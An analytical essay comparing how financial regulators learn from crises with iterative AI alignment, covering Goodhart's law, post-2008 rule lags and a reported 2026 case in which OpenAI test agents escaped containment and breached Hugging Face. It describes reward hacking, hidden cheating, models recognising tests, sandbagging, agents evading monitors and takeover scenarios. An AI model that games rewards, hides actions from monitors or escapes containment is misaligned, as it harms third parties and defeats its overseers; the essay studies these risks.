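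Here the regulators made concessions, so the new rule in Kane's sequence does not have to be stricter than the old one. In *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, Charles Goodhart and four other economists expect rules to become ever more complicated, because firms find loopholes and regulators close them slowly. They doubt that the rules become any harder to get round. They also suggest that if firms are not trying to avoid a rule, it may not be restraining them.

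### Goodhart's boundary problem

Business can also move to firms that the rule never covered. Goodhart (2008) argues in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* that an effective rule usually makes regulated firms less profitable than those just outside it. Customers and investors then move to the unregulated firms for better terms. In a crisis they rush back to the protected, regulated firms, and the firms they leave have to sell assets in a hurry. Tighter rules can therefore enlarge the part of the system most likely to suffer a run.

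One popular reform, "narrow banking", would have the government protect only banks that held very safe assets and let all other lenders fail. But these assets earn little, so narrow banks could not pay attractive interest. Most savers would put their money elsewhere in good times, and once enough voters had done so, they would demand that the government protect that money too.

Britain had a crisis of this kind in 1973. Fringe banks, which were lenders outside the main controls, had financed much of a property boom and collapsed when it ended. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the sounder ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks. Size limits also create a boundary, and *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* notes that firms tend to cluster just below such limits.

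Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, regulators have tried to limit large banks' risky lending to companies that private-equity investors were buying. According to Charles Calomiris's Cato Institute article, other lenders took over this business "dollar-for-dollar". Calomiris considers the regulators' effort futile, but that follows only if they wanted to stop the lending itself.

If regulators wanted to protect the banks, moving risk out of them may have worked, because a loss at an investment fund that can safely fail does not endanger depositors. Goodhart and the other economists give the example of Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London. British regulators were relieved that foreign banks had financed it instead of British ones. The conduits did not protect the banks, because the risk came back to the banks as soon as investors left.

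### AI companies and the edge of the rules

One obvious way for AI companies to get round a rule is to stay below its threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter oversight, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A developer could use slightly fewer calculations and make up the difference with better data. The threshold has worked if the resulting model is less dangerous, but if the model is just as dangerous, the developer has avoided the rule without reducing the risk.

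*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that fixed thresholds invite this kind of behaviour and proposes requirements that move with the pace of the industry. Its evidence comes from banks, so for AI this is still a prediction. Since there are few leading AI developers, regulators might notice one that stopped just short of a threshold, but they would have to show that its model was as dangerous as those above the threshold.

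The other way to get round rules is to keep a model inside the company, since most product rules apply when a company releases something to the public. Mehta notes that developers often use their most capable models internally first, for research, testing and production. The AI Act imposes some duties during development, but tools that a company never means to sell are largely outside any formal regime. A company may have ordinary reasons to delay a release, so internal use isn't necessarily an attempt to avoid the rules. It carries risk either way, as when OpenAI's staff ran into the unwanted actions of its model for long-running tasks.

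Developers could also influence the measurements a rule depends on. Mehta proposes multiplying three numbers to estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do: the computation used in training, a factor from 0 to 1 for how independently the model can act, and another for how many systems and users it can reach. If the computation counts as 100 and the factors are 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 10. If the developer argues that the reach factor is only 0.1, the result falls to 5, although the model has not changed. Mehta also notes that a capable model in complete isolation would score almost zero, even though its reach could grow quickly once someone connected it to other systems. The paper therefore proposes a minimum value for reach.

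Banks that use their own models to set risk weights have the same opportunity. Regulators responded with a floor, so a bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank has to use 72.5. Mehta wants a similar floor for AI, based on standard tables and outside audits. It would limit how much a developer can gain by rating its own systems too favourably, but it would depend on the standard tables being roughly right, which the standard rules for conduits were not.

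### Training that rewards passing the test

A developer that wants its system to be safe and follows every rule can still produce one that passes a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Training adjusts a system towards whatever scores well, and the score never exactly matches the aim.

Suppose people rate a system's answers. Each score s is the sum of the answer's true quality, q, and an error, e, which is how much the rater overrates it. If q and e vary independently and follow bell curves with variances σ_q² and σ_e², then an answer that scores s points above average is, on average, better than average by

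s × σ_q² ÷ (σ_q² + σ_e²).

The rest of the score is error. If the errors vary half as widely as quality does, their variance is a quarter as large, and on average a fifth of the points an answer scores above the mean are error. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then 8 points better and overrated by 2. If developers train the system until its answers score 20 points above average, the answers are 16 points better and overrated by 4. Training has improved the system, but it has also doubled an error that the raters cannot see. In practice the result could be worse, because a capable system may find answers that raise the error and lower the quality.

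John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that this makes the remaining problems harder to find. The argument has a weaker and a stronger form. For example, a system might have 100 kinds of fault, of which raters can notice 80. In the weaker form, training removes 70 of those and leaves 30, including the 20 that raters can't notice. The system is much safer, but raters now see only 10 kinds of fault and may conclude that it is nearly finished. In the stronger form, training removes only 60 and changes another 10 so that raters no longer notice them. That leaves 40, of which 30 are invisible to raters, up from 20 at the start.

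Wentworth considers the objection that companies constantly give staff reasons to hide problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that the problems do stay hidden, often until a disaster, and that we have survived because people with twentieth-century tools could hardly have destroyed humanity by accident. This reply depends on how powerful future AI becomes, but his claim that problems stay hidden applies to weak systems too.

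Paul Christiano argues more broadly in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but someone trying to help Bob decide whether to vote for her has no such quick measure of success. Machine learning makes the first kind of goal much easier to pursue and helps less with the second. People therefore use proxies, such as reported crimes for actual crimes, and a powerful system could lower the number of reports by discouraging victims from coming forward.

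Christiano expects people to cope for a while by noticing when a proxy fails, improving it and adding restrictions, which resembles Kane's sequence of rule, avoidance and new rule. In Christiano's account, the systems eventually become too complicated for people to correct the proxies unaided, so people use machines to help and have to judge those machines by another proxy. Regulators may be slower than banks, but people can usually understand a loophole once someone explains it. Christiano's scenario depends on people no longer being able to do so, and he doesn't estimate when that might happen.

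### What developers and testers have found

Tests of recent models support the weaker form of Wentworth's argument and offer some support for the stronger one. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model they were training on programming tasks often passed the automatic checks without doing the work. They caught much of this cheating by reading the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. As an experiment, they then trained the model not to write down such reasoning. The cheating fell only slightly, and much of what remained no longer showed in the text. The training had weakened a good way of detecting the problem, and the researchers recommended that developers avoid it.

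In June 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an estimate of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider these figures robust. A regulator that relied on the time horizon would have to choose between numbers that differ by a factor of about 25.

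METR could produce a range because it caught the cheating, so testers can still detect much of it. However, they cannot count the attempts they missed, and a developer selling a product has less reason than an outside group to look hard for attempts that would lower its score.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it thought someone was testing it. Mehta cites earlier studies in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. As an invented example, suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 test situations and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 10 per cent of the others. Testers would see ten failures, a rate of 1 per cent, but in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 10 per cent. A model that notices a test does not necessarily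 behave differently, but testers have to find out whether it does before they can rely on a good result.

The official capital ratio lost its value as evidence in the same way. Acharya and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. At the large banks they studied, total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006, so the banks held more assets for each dollar of risk that the rules counted.

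### Whether intent matters

The bankers who set up conduits knew what the capital rule was for. A 2003 Moody's guide advertised that a conduit let a bank finance its customers without holding extra capital. A trained system may get round a rule without knowing its purpose. If an answer that fools the raters scores well, training makes similar answers more likely, whether or not the system has any representation of the raters' purpose or a goal of defeating it.

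Banks can also get round rules without anyone planning it, so they differ less from trained systems than they seem to. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2010), in the working-paper version of *Securitization without risk transfer*, allow that managers may have overlooked the danger because of poor risk management or a focus on short-term profit. A bank that happened to use cheap funding would have grown faster than its rivals, and its managers would have been promoted. Wentworth similarly argues that selection is enough to hide problems in organisations in general, even if no employee is trying to hide them.

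Intent does affect which remedies work. Regulators can fine a banker, who will then avoid similar tricks that nobody has caught yet, for fear of another fine. Penalties in training work differently. Suppose cheating gains a system 1 point when raters miss it and costs 10 points when they catch it, and they catch one case in five. On average, cheating then scores

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2,

so training discourages it. But this holds only if nothing distinguishes the cases that raters catch from those they miss. If something does, training can discourage cheating in the first group and reward it in the second.

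A system with no intent can also be easier to correct, because it does not try to keep its faults. A firm might hire lawyers to defend a loophole or persuade Congress to exempt it. This advantage may not last. Christiano worries that training will eventually produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because good scores would help it gain influence, and a test of whether it seemed trustworthy would reward it for seeming so. He finds it plausible that this will happen by default, but says he does not know how often. One reason he gives for hope is that developers modify a system gradually, so they may produce one that does roughly what they want before it is capable enough for that strategy to work.

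### Changing the system itself

Defenders of iterative alignment can reply that a developer has powers no bank regulator has. A regulator can change a bank's reporting and capital requirements but not what its managers want. A developer can retrain a system, return to an earlier version, change its training data, or examine its internal workings. A fix made to one copy can be applied to all of them, and the system has no shareholders demanding a higher return.

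This advantage makes the comparison with finance less discouraging, but how far it helps depends on what the developer changes. If the developer penalises every visible sign of cheating, the repair works through the same scores that caused the problem, as in the OpenAI experiment. The developer can instead correct the task or the scoring so that cheating no longer raises the score, and keep at least one way of detecting cheating out of training, for the same reason that developers should set aside some situations before they design a fix.

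Spain and Portugal did something similar with conduits. Their regulators required the same capital whether a bank kept its loans or moved them to a conduit, so moving them saved no capital. The regulators therefore did not have to detect evasion or judge each bank's motives. American regulators could have done this in 2004, since the accountants had already proposed treating conduits as part of the bank. The equivalent in AI is to repair a faulty score. This is easiest for tasks such as programming, where developers can often check whether the work is right. It is hardest for Christiano's other kind of goal, such as helping Bob decide how to vote, because developers have no reliable measure to replace the faulty one.

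## How long a lesson takes to learn

A lesson takes time to learn even when nobody forgets it or finds a way round it. The learning lag is the time from a failure to a fix that is in force and has been shown to work. It has four stages. Detection ends when the people who could act know that something has gone wrong, diagnosis when they know why, remedy when a change takes effect, and proof when there is good evidence that the change works.

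The remedy can come before the diagnosis, as when a company switches off a faulty system before finding the fault. A repair can also be finished before it takes effect. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they released no new version at the time, so the correction did not reach users.

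### The timetable after 2008

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, everyone could see that something was wrong. Congress voted money to rescue the banks within three weeks, but changing the rules took much longer.

| Date | Event | Months since Lehman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails | 0 |
| July 2010 | Dodd-Frank becomes law | 22 |
| January 2011 | The official inquiry publishes its findings | 28 |
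| December 2013 | Regulators adopt the Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit | 63 |
| July 2015 | Banks have to comply with the Volcker rule | 82 |
| December 2017 | International supervisors complete Basel III, their post-crisis agreement on bank capital | 111 |
| July 2023 | American regulators propose rules for the last part of Basel III | 178 |
| March 2026 | They withdraw that proposal and publish a new one | 210 |
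| December 2026 | The new rules are still not final at the start of the month | 219 |

Congress had appointed a commission to explain the crisis, but Dodd-Frank became law six months before the commission reported. The commission's four Republican members rejected its conclusions.

The last Basel rules have also changed direction. The 2023 proposal would have raised large banks' capital requirements, but the 2026 version would cut them by about 5 per cent, according to *Lazít a Fed* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The Federal Reserve's Michelle Bowman told a House committee on 1 December that she expected to finish the rules by the end of the year. *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, in the Turkish magazine Capital, reports that she called them long overdue because supervisors had agreed the core standards more than ten years earlier.

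One remaining dispute is about credit that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused limit on a credit card. Banks hold no capital against it today. The proposal would count 10 per cent of it, so $100 million of unused credit lines to ordinary companies would need about $0.8 million of capital. Banks say this would make them offer less credit. Regulators reply that a bank might not cancel the credit in a crisis, even though it could. The conduits of 2007 raised a similar question about banks' promises to lend, and officials were still negotiating over it 19 years later.

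The 18-year figure overstates how long banks went without better protection, since they raised capital well before the last rules were ready. The 22-month figure may be too short, because investors began running from the conduits in August 2007, 13 months before Lehman failed. The proof stage has no agreed end because economists still dispute how much safer the reforms made banks, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before the last reforms were finished.

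### What 22 months would mean in AI

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that time horizons, METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, double about every four months. The institute's estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's is in *When AI builds itself*. If D is the doubling time and L is the learning lag, task length grows during the lag by a factor of

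2^(L ÷ D).

Dodd-Frank passed 22 months after Lehman failed. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, it would grow about 45-fold in that time. Systems that could do one-hour tasks at the time of a failure would be doing 45-hour tasks, about a week of a person's work, when a similar law passed.

This figure depends heavily on its inputs. If the doubling time were seven months, the factor would be about 9. If we counted from August 2007 and kept the four-month doubling time, it would be about 430. The trend may also change.

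The time horizon measures skill, so even an exact factor of 45 would not mean that AI had become 45 times as dangerous or 45 times as hard to align. Longer tasks give a system more opportunity to do harm, but a skilled system can be well behaved. The calculation also does not show that a fix would be out of date. Deposit insurance kept small savers calm for decades while banks grew enormously. Congress took 22 months, so the comparison applies mainly to fixes that a law has to impose on every developer. If governments again took that long, they would be writing rules for systems that developers had already replaced several times.

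### The breach of Hugging Face

An incident in 2026 made the AI industry's own lag measurable. OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions by themselves, could find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
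| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | about −43 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue | −12 |
| 9 July | The first known action of the attack | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 4 |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible | 11 |
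| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and raised its security standards | 40 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports | 48 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts preparations for its largest models | 50 |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited access to the internet, and OpenAI pauses again | 73 |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training | 84 |
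| 22 October | The outside groups publish a review of OpenAI's monitoring | 105 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The agents had entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch without knowing that the agents were its own. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

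The eleven days from attack to recognition do not include the earlier warning signs. Staff had seen agents misbehaving nearly eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection, and the people on duty on 27 June decided they did not need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. The examiners at Silicon Valley Bank had made a similar mistake, underrating evidence they already had.

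Diagnosis was fast by the standards of finance. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, and the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

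OpenAI's report also found that training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their intended tools did not work, and some earned rewards for it. One agent that was asked to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and got full credit.

OpenAI acted before it had a diagnosis. It says that immediately after the incident it stopped its most advanced models from doing some kinds of work in its research systems, including running code. It then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that during the two-week pause the company strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weak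 points and extended its monitoring. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the higher standards brought great cost and delay.

### The September escape

Twenty-three days after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training the same day and says it contained the incident. This time the company barred or restricted internet access across its research environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found unknown software flaws and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

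During the pause, on 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. If the report is right, testers found the problem before customers could use the model, so the learning lag began before any public failure.

Whether September's failure repeated July's depends on how broadly we describe the cause. In July the agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and in September through a configuration error. Fixing the flaw would not have prevented the second escape, so in this narrow sense the failure was new. But both times a model that was meant to stay contained found a way out, and OpenAI had already reported that its training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. If the lesson of July was that capable agents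 will look for ways out, OpenAI had not fully acted on it by September.

The evidence does not settle whether the September model had learned the habit from faulty rewards. The fixes that OpenAI described in October were mostly repairs, network restrictions, monitoring and better ways to shut systems down, which can contain the habit without removing it. Still, closing a whole class of exits is an improvement over closing one, and OpenAI reacted within a day in September, whereas it had missed signals for weeks before July.

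By the narrowest count, 84 days passed between the first known action of the attack and the resumption of training on 1 October. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by about 60 per cent in that time. Silicon Valley Bank had not finished repairing its emergency cash plan 16 months after examiners found fault with it. Both delays involve a single firm repairing its own systems, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the 84 days with the time Congress took to pass Dodd-Frank.

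By the stricter definition, the AI lag had not ended by late October, because the proof was incomplete. OpenAI reported that its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out harder routes. METR and Redwood had each sent a researcher into the company from 21 July to 11 August, and they found a way agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified this claim, and that they published only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details.

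### Reasons to expect faster learning in AI

There are only a few leading AI developers, so a lesson has to reach fewer firms than in banking. In the weeks after the July breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But all three developers had experienced the failure themselves, so the small number of firms did not protect the others from it. Mehta warns that a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may work at another before either has finished its internal review. He proposes a government clearing house that would pass reports to specialist groups. American agencies cannot currently require such reports, so he suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

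Developers can also confirm a fix much faster than a bank regulator can. If a fault appears in a share p of test runs, the chance that n runs in a row show no fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below p once this chance falls to 0.05. For a fault that appears once in a thousand runs, that takes about 3,000 clean runs, which a large company could complete in a day. For a banking crisis that comes once in 40 years, it takes about 118 years without a crisis.

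The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is uncertain if models can recognise tests. It also assumes that running one agent is a complete test, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together through their message board. If a fault appears only when hundreds of agents cooperate, each of the 3,000 runs needs hundreds of agents, and the proof becomes slow and expensive again.

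The most ambitious hope is that AI systems will do the learning themselves. In automated alignment research, AI systems find out why other AI systems misbehave and develop fixes. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, so that its safeguards improve as its models do. The escape tests in September are some evidence for this, because within 11 days agents found weaknesses that the company's staff had missed.

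However, escaping is an unusually convenient task for a machine to work on, because anyone can check whether the agent has reached the internet. It is much harder to check whether a model no longer has the goal of escaping or has merely stopped trying while someone is watching. Progress on the first kind of problem is weak evidence of progress on the second. Using a company's own models as testers also carries some risk, because they may share the blind spots of the models they test.

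Automation may also fail to help fixes keep up with capabilities. Suppose a 90-day lag includes 60 days of analysis and testing that agents could do, and 30 days of decisions, outside checks and waiting for evidence from real use. If agents do their part ten times as fast, the lag falls to 36 days. But agents that good would also speed up capabilities research. If the doubling time fell from 120 days to 48, the lag would still be three-quarters of a doubling. Automated research gives developers more rounds of correction per doubling only if it speeds up fixes more than it speeds up capabilities.

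### Fixes for models that developers soon replace

Developers test each fix on a model they will soon replace, and this is the reason for doubt that bears most directly on the 2026 record. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July and published their findings three months later. OpenAI was already extending the system during the review, and by the time the findings came out it had released a new model, GPT-6 Astra. If a company replaces its best model every four months and needs three months to prove that a fix works, the proof is available only for the last month before the model is replaced. If the proof takes five months, it arrives after the model has been replaced.

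How much this matters depends on what the fix changed. A stronger barrier stays in place for the next model, although a more capable model may be better at getting through it. Changes to training are less certain to carry over, because developers train the next model again, often on different data and with different rewards. Optimists reply that the effects of misalignment will grow with capability but its causes will stay much the same, so a lesson learned on a weaker system will usually apply to a stronger one. The two incidents of 2026 give this some support, since agents looked for ways out in both. But OpenAI knew the general cause in August, and that was not enough to predict where the opening would be in September.

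### Preparing the response beforehand

Officials and developers can shorten the lag by deciding what to do before anything fails. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, compared the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic to learn how governments might prepare for an AI crisis. It concluded that crises speed up the use of existing institutions but rarely create new ones from scratch. Central banks and finance ministries already had the people and the legal powers to act in 2008. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers in 2020, so governments each improvised their own response.

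WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and locked British hospitals out of their records. The attackers used a known software weakness, which Microsoft had issued a fix for two months earlier. Many hospitals had not installed it, so their lag was entirely in the remedy stage. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a web address. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but little changed internationally, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with the authority to act.

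Three cases, chosen because they differ, cannot prove that preparation works, and the 2008 example is less encouraging than Chatham House suggests. Chatham House credits the quick response partly to a shared understanding of how financial trouble spreads. Officials did understand the panic well enough to stop it, but economists still argue about what caused it, and the new rules took years. Preparation seems to have sped up the emergency measures much more than the lasting reforms. Chatham House warns that the opportunity for reform closes as attention shifts and established interests recover.

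For AI, it recommends investing in government safety institutes, networks for exchanging technical information, and agreements that countries can activate quickly. Mehta's more specific plan would assign a group to each type of threat, with instructions already written for steps such as disconnecting a system or withdrawing its access. To match the pace of AI, he would also review safety requirements on cycles of weeks to a few quarters, compared with several years for banks.

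If staff had been instructed to stop any test in which agents communicate through an unapproved channel, they would have ended the test behind the July breach two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems, on 27 June. They would also have stopped some harmless tests. If one alert in fifty came before a breach, staff would interrupt 49 harmless tests for each breach they prevented. A developer might well accept that if each interruption delayed a test by a day, since OpenAI lost two weeks of training on its latest models because of the July breach.

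## Whether the first large failure can be survived

Every banking crisis so far has left a country with a functioning population and officials who could write new rules. A misaligned AI system with enough power might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. This is the main reason to doubt that finance is a good model for iterative alignment, and it holds even if AI developers learn faster and better than bankers do.

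### Failures that end the learning

Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. He lists global recessions, even major ones, among the dangers that humanity can recover from. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either end the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could achieve.

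Bostrom concludes that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, so people have to foresee them and pay for prevention before the first disaster. Societies have little practice at this, because they learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and wars by living through many of them. But foresight worked in one of his examples. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not safely find out by trying, so they relied on calculation, which correctly showed that it would not. They had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, though, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a trained AI system will behave.

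Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, applies the same reasoning to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He accepts that developers can learn a lot from weak systems, but argues that they cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone. They therefore have to train a system where misbehaviour does little harm and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where misbehaviour would be fatal. He does not think alignment is impossible, and expects that people would find a working method within a century if they could go back four years and try again each time AI destroyed the world. He also thinks a careful developer cannot simply wait, because he expects about five other developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first one that can.

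The two best-known dangers in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a fast takeoff and a deceptive system, could each bring developers to the critical try without useful practice. Wentworth reasons that if trial and error works, humanity probably survives anyway, so researchers should concentrate on the worlds where it fails. This argument does not show that those worlds are likely, and it depends on whether researchers can do anything useful in them.

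### What past survival proves

Laeven and Valencia have recorded well over a hundred banking crises since 1970, and the societies that went through them survived. This is evidence that banking crises are survivable, because people elsewhere would have noticed if one had destroyed a country. A good explanation is that a banking crisis destroys financial claims and cuts off lending but leaves farms, factories and skilled workers in place.

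We cannot use the record in the same way for a disaster that would kill everyone. Suppose a type of global failure has a probability p of killing everyone. People looking back at their history will find no such disaster, whether p is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, because nobody would be alive to look back after one. To estimate p, we have to study how the failure would happen, as the physicists did with the atmosphere.

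### The arithmetic of ten failures

Let p now be the chance that the first large AI failure is ruinous, and suppose that the risk at each later failure is r times the risk at the one before. The chance of surviving n failures is

(1 − p) × (1 − rp) × (1 − r²p) × … × (1 − rⁿ⁻¹p).

If p is 10 per cent, the chance of surviving ten failures depends heavily on r.

| What happens after each failure | r | Risk at the tenth failure | Chance of surviving all ten |
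| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lesson halves the next risk | 0.5 | 0.02% | 81% |
| Nobody learns anything useful | 1 | 10% | 35% |
| The risk grows by a quarter | 1.25 | 75% | 1% |

In the first row, more than half of the danger comes from the first failure, and the chance of surviving an endless series of failures is about 81 per cent. Even in the third row, people would be more likely than not to survive the first four failures, with a 53 per cent chance against 82 per cent in the first row. Surviving four failures would therefore be only weak evidence that the lessons were working.

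The dispute is mainly about r, which combines two effects. Learning lowers the risk from a system of a given power, but the next system is more powerful. If each lesson halves the risk and each new system would otherwise be 2.5 times as dangerous, r is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. Developers could then learn a lot from every failure and still face a greater risk each time.

Yudkowsky also disputes the starting value, because he thinks that a powerful system built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. If p were 50 per cent, the chance of surviving ten failures would be 29 per cent even if each lesson halved the next risk. In banking crises p is close to zero, so a country could recover many times even if r were above 1.

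### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to get the critical try right, but he argues that they can learn about alignment from earlier failures. They can build small models that show alignment failures and use ordinary research methods to find out what works. He thinks the critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions, but only somewhat harder for scientists. A company can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force it to solve the problem in time. Bankers were in a similar position before 2008, when they could profit from mortgage securities for years without having to find out whether the securities were sound.

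In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that critical tries are common. When you drink from a new bottle of water, you bet your life that it isn't poisoned, and you would learn nothing from being wrong, but this doesn't matter because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The claim that worries Carlsmith is that developers cannot practise this way with AI.

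Yudkowsky is pessimistic mainly because he thinks some problems appear only in highly capable systems. One is that a system may deliberately behave better to deceive its developers. He guesses that this deception will arise about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, so if there were 20 in all, about ten would first appear in systems that could already be hiding them. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. If they can't solve it, they fail whether or not the other ten problems exist, and if they do solve it, they can see the other ten and work on them. His reply is convincing if researchers solve deception completely. If their method catches only most of it, some of the later problems could stay hidden without their knowing.

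Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much conditions will change between the last safe test and the first dangerous use. Yudkowsky expects a drastic change. Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require one, because developers can keep training as the system gradually becomes more intelligent. They would then see many smaller failures and could test each fix on a system only slightly weaker than the next one. But he also expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world in years, or possibly months. His gradual takeoff would therefore still have to leave developers enough time to learn from each failure, and that learning can lag behind releases, as it did when OpenAI's 2026 monitoring review came out after the company had released a new model.

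Developers can learn quickly by trial and error about some faults and hardly at all about others. They can sometimes make a hidden fault easier to study, for instance by training a small model to deceive them and checking whether their methods detect the deception. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help if developers foresaw the right problems, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that also worked on the real system, but he doubts that they will manage all three.

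### Avoiding some critical tries

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could take over the world if they tried. From then on, humanity's safety depends on what the systems choose to do, no longer on what they are unable to do. He distinguishes four ways that moment could arrive, and thinks people could prevent or delay some of them.

| Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
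| --- | --- |
| One AI agent alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| A group of agents working together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain each other, and stop them coordinating |
| Many agents acting separately at about the same time | Harder, because a war or one agent's rebellion could prompt the others without any communication |
| Many agents acting separately over a long period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

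The first two defences work against each other. To stop a highly capable AI hacker, a government may need an equally capable AI defending its computers, and if the two can cooperate, it faces a dangerous group instead of one dangerous agent. Carlsmith thinks this is worryingly hard to avoid, although humans, tools that are not agents and better defensive technology could do some of the work.

### Could careful iteration succeed?

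The novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms tests Wentworth's case on an imagined example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). Yunna is an AI of roughly human level that runs as thousands of cooperating copies, comparable to a thousand very clever people who think quickly. Her developers have trained her to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and let people shut her down, but she has learned this imperfectly because their training examples contain mistakes. The developers can read her reasoning, examine her internal workings and set traps for her. Harms asks whether they could gradually make her fully corrigible without a disaster.

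He thinks they would probably fail, but does not think anyone can know this in advance, as Wentworth claims to. Harms puts the chance of ruin at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from people being confused about what they want. If the three are independent, the chance of success is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent.

He offers this as thinking out loud, and the result also assumes that the three outcomes are independent. If the same things, such as the team's skill, decided all three, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent, and if avoiding one danger made the others worse, it could fall to zero.

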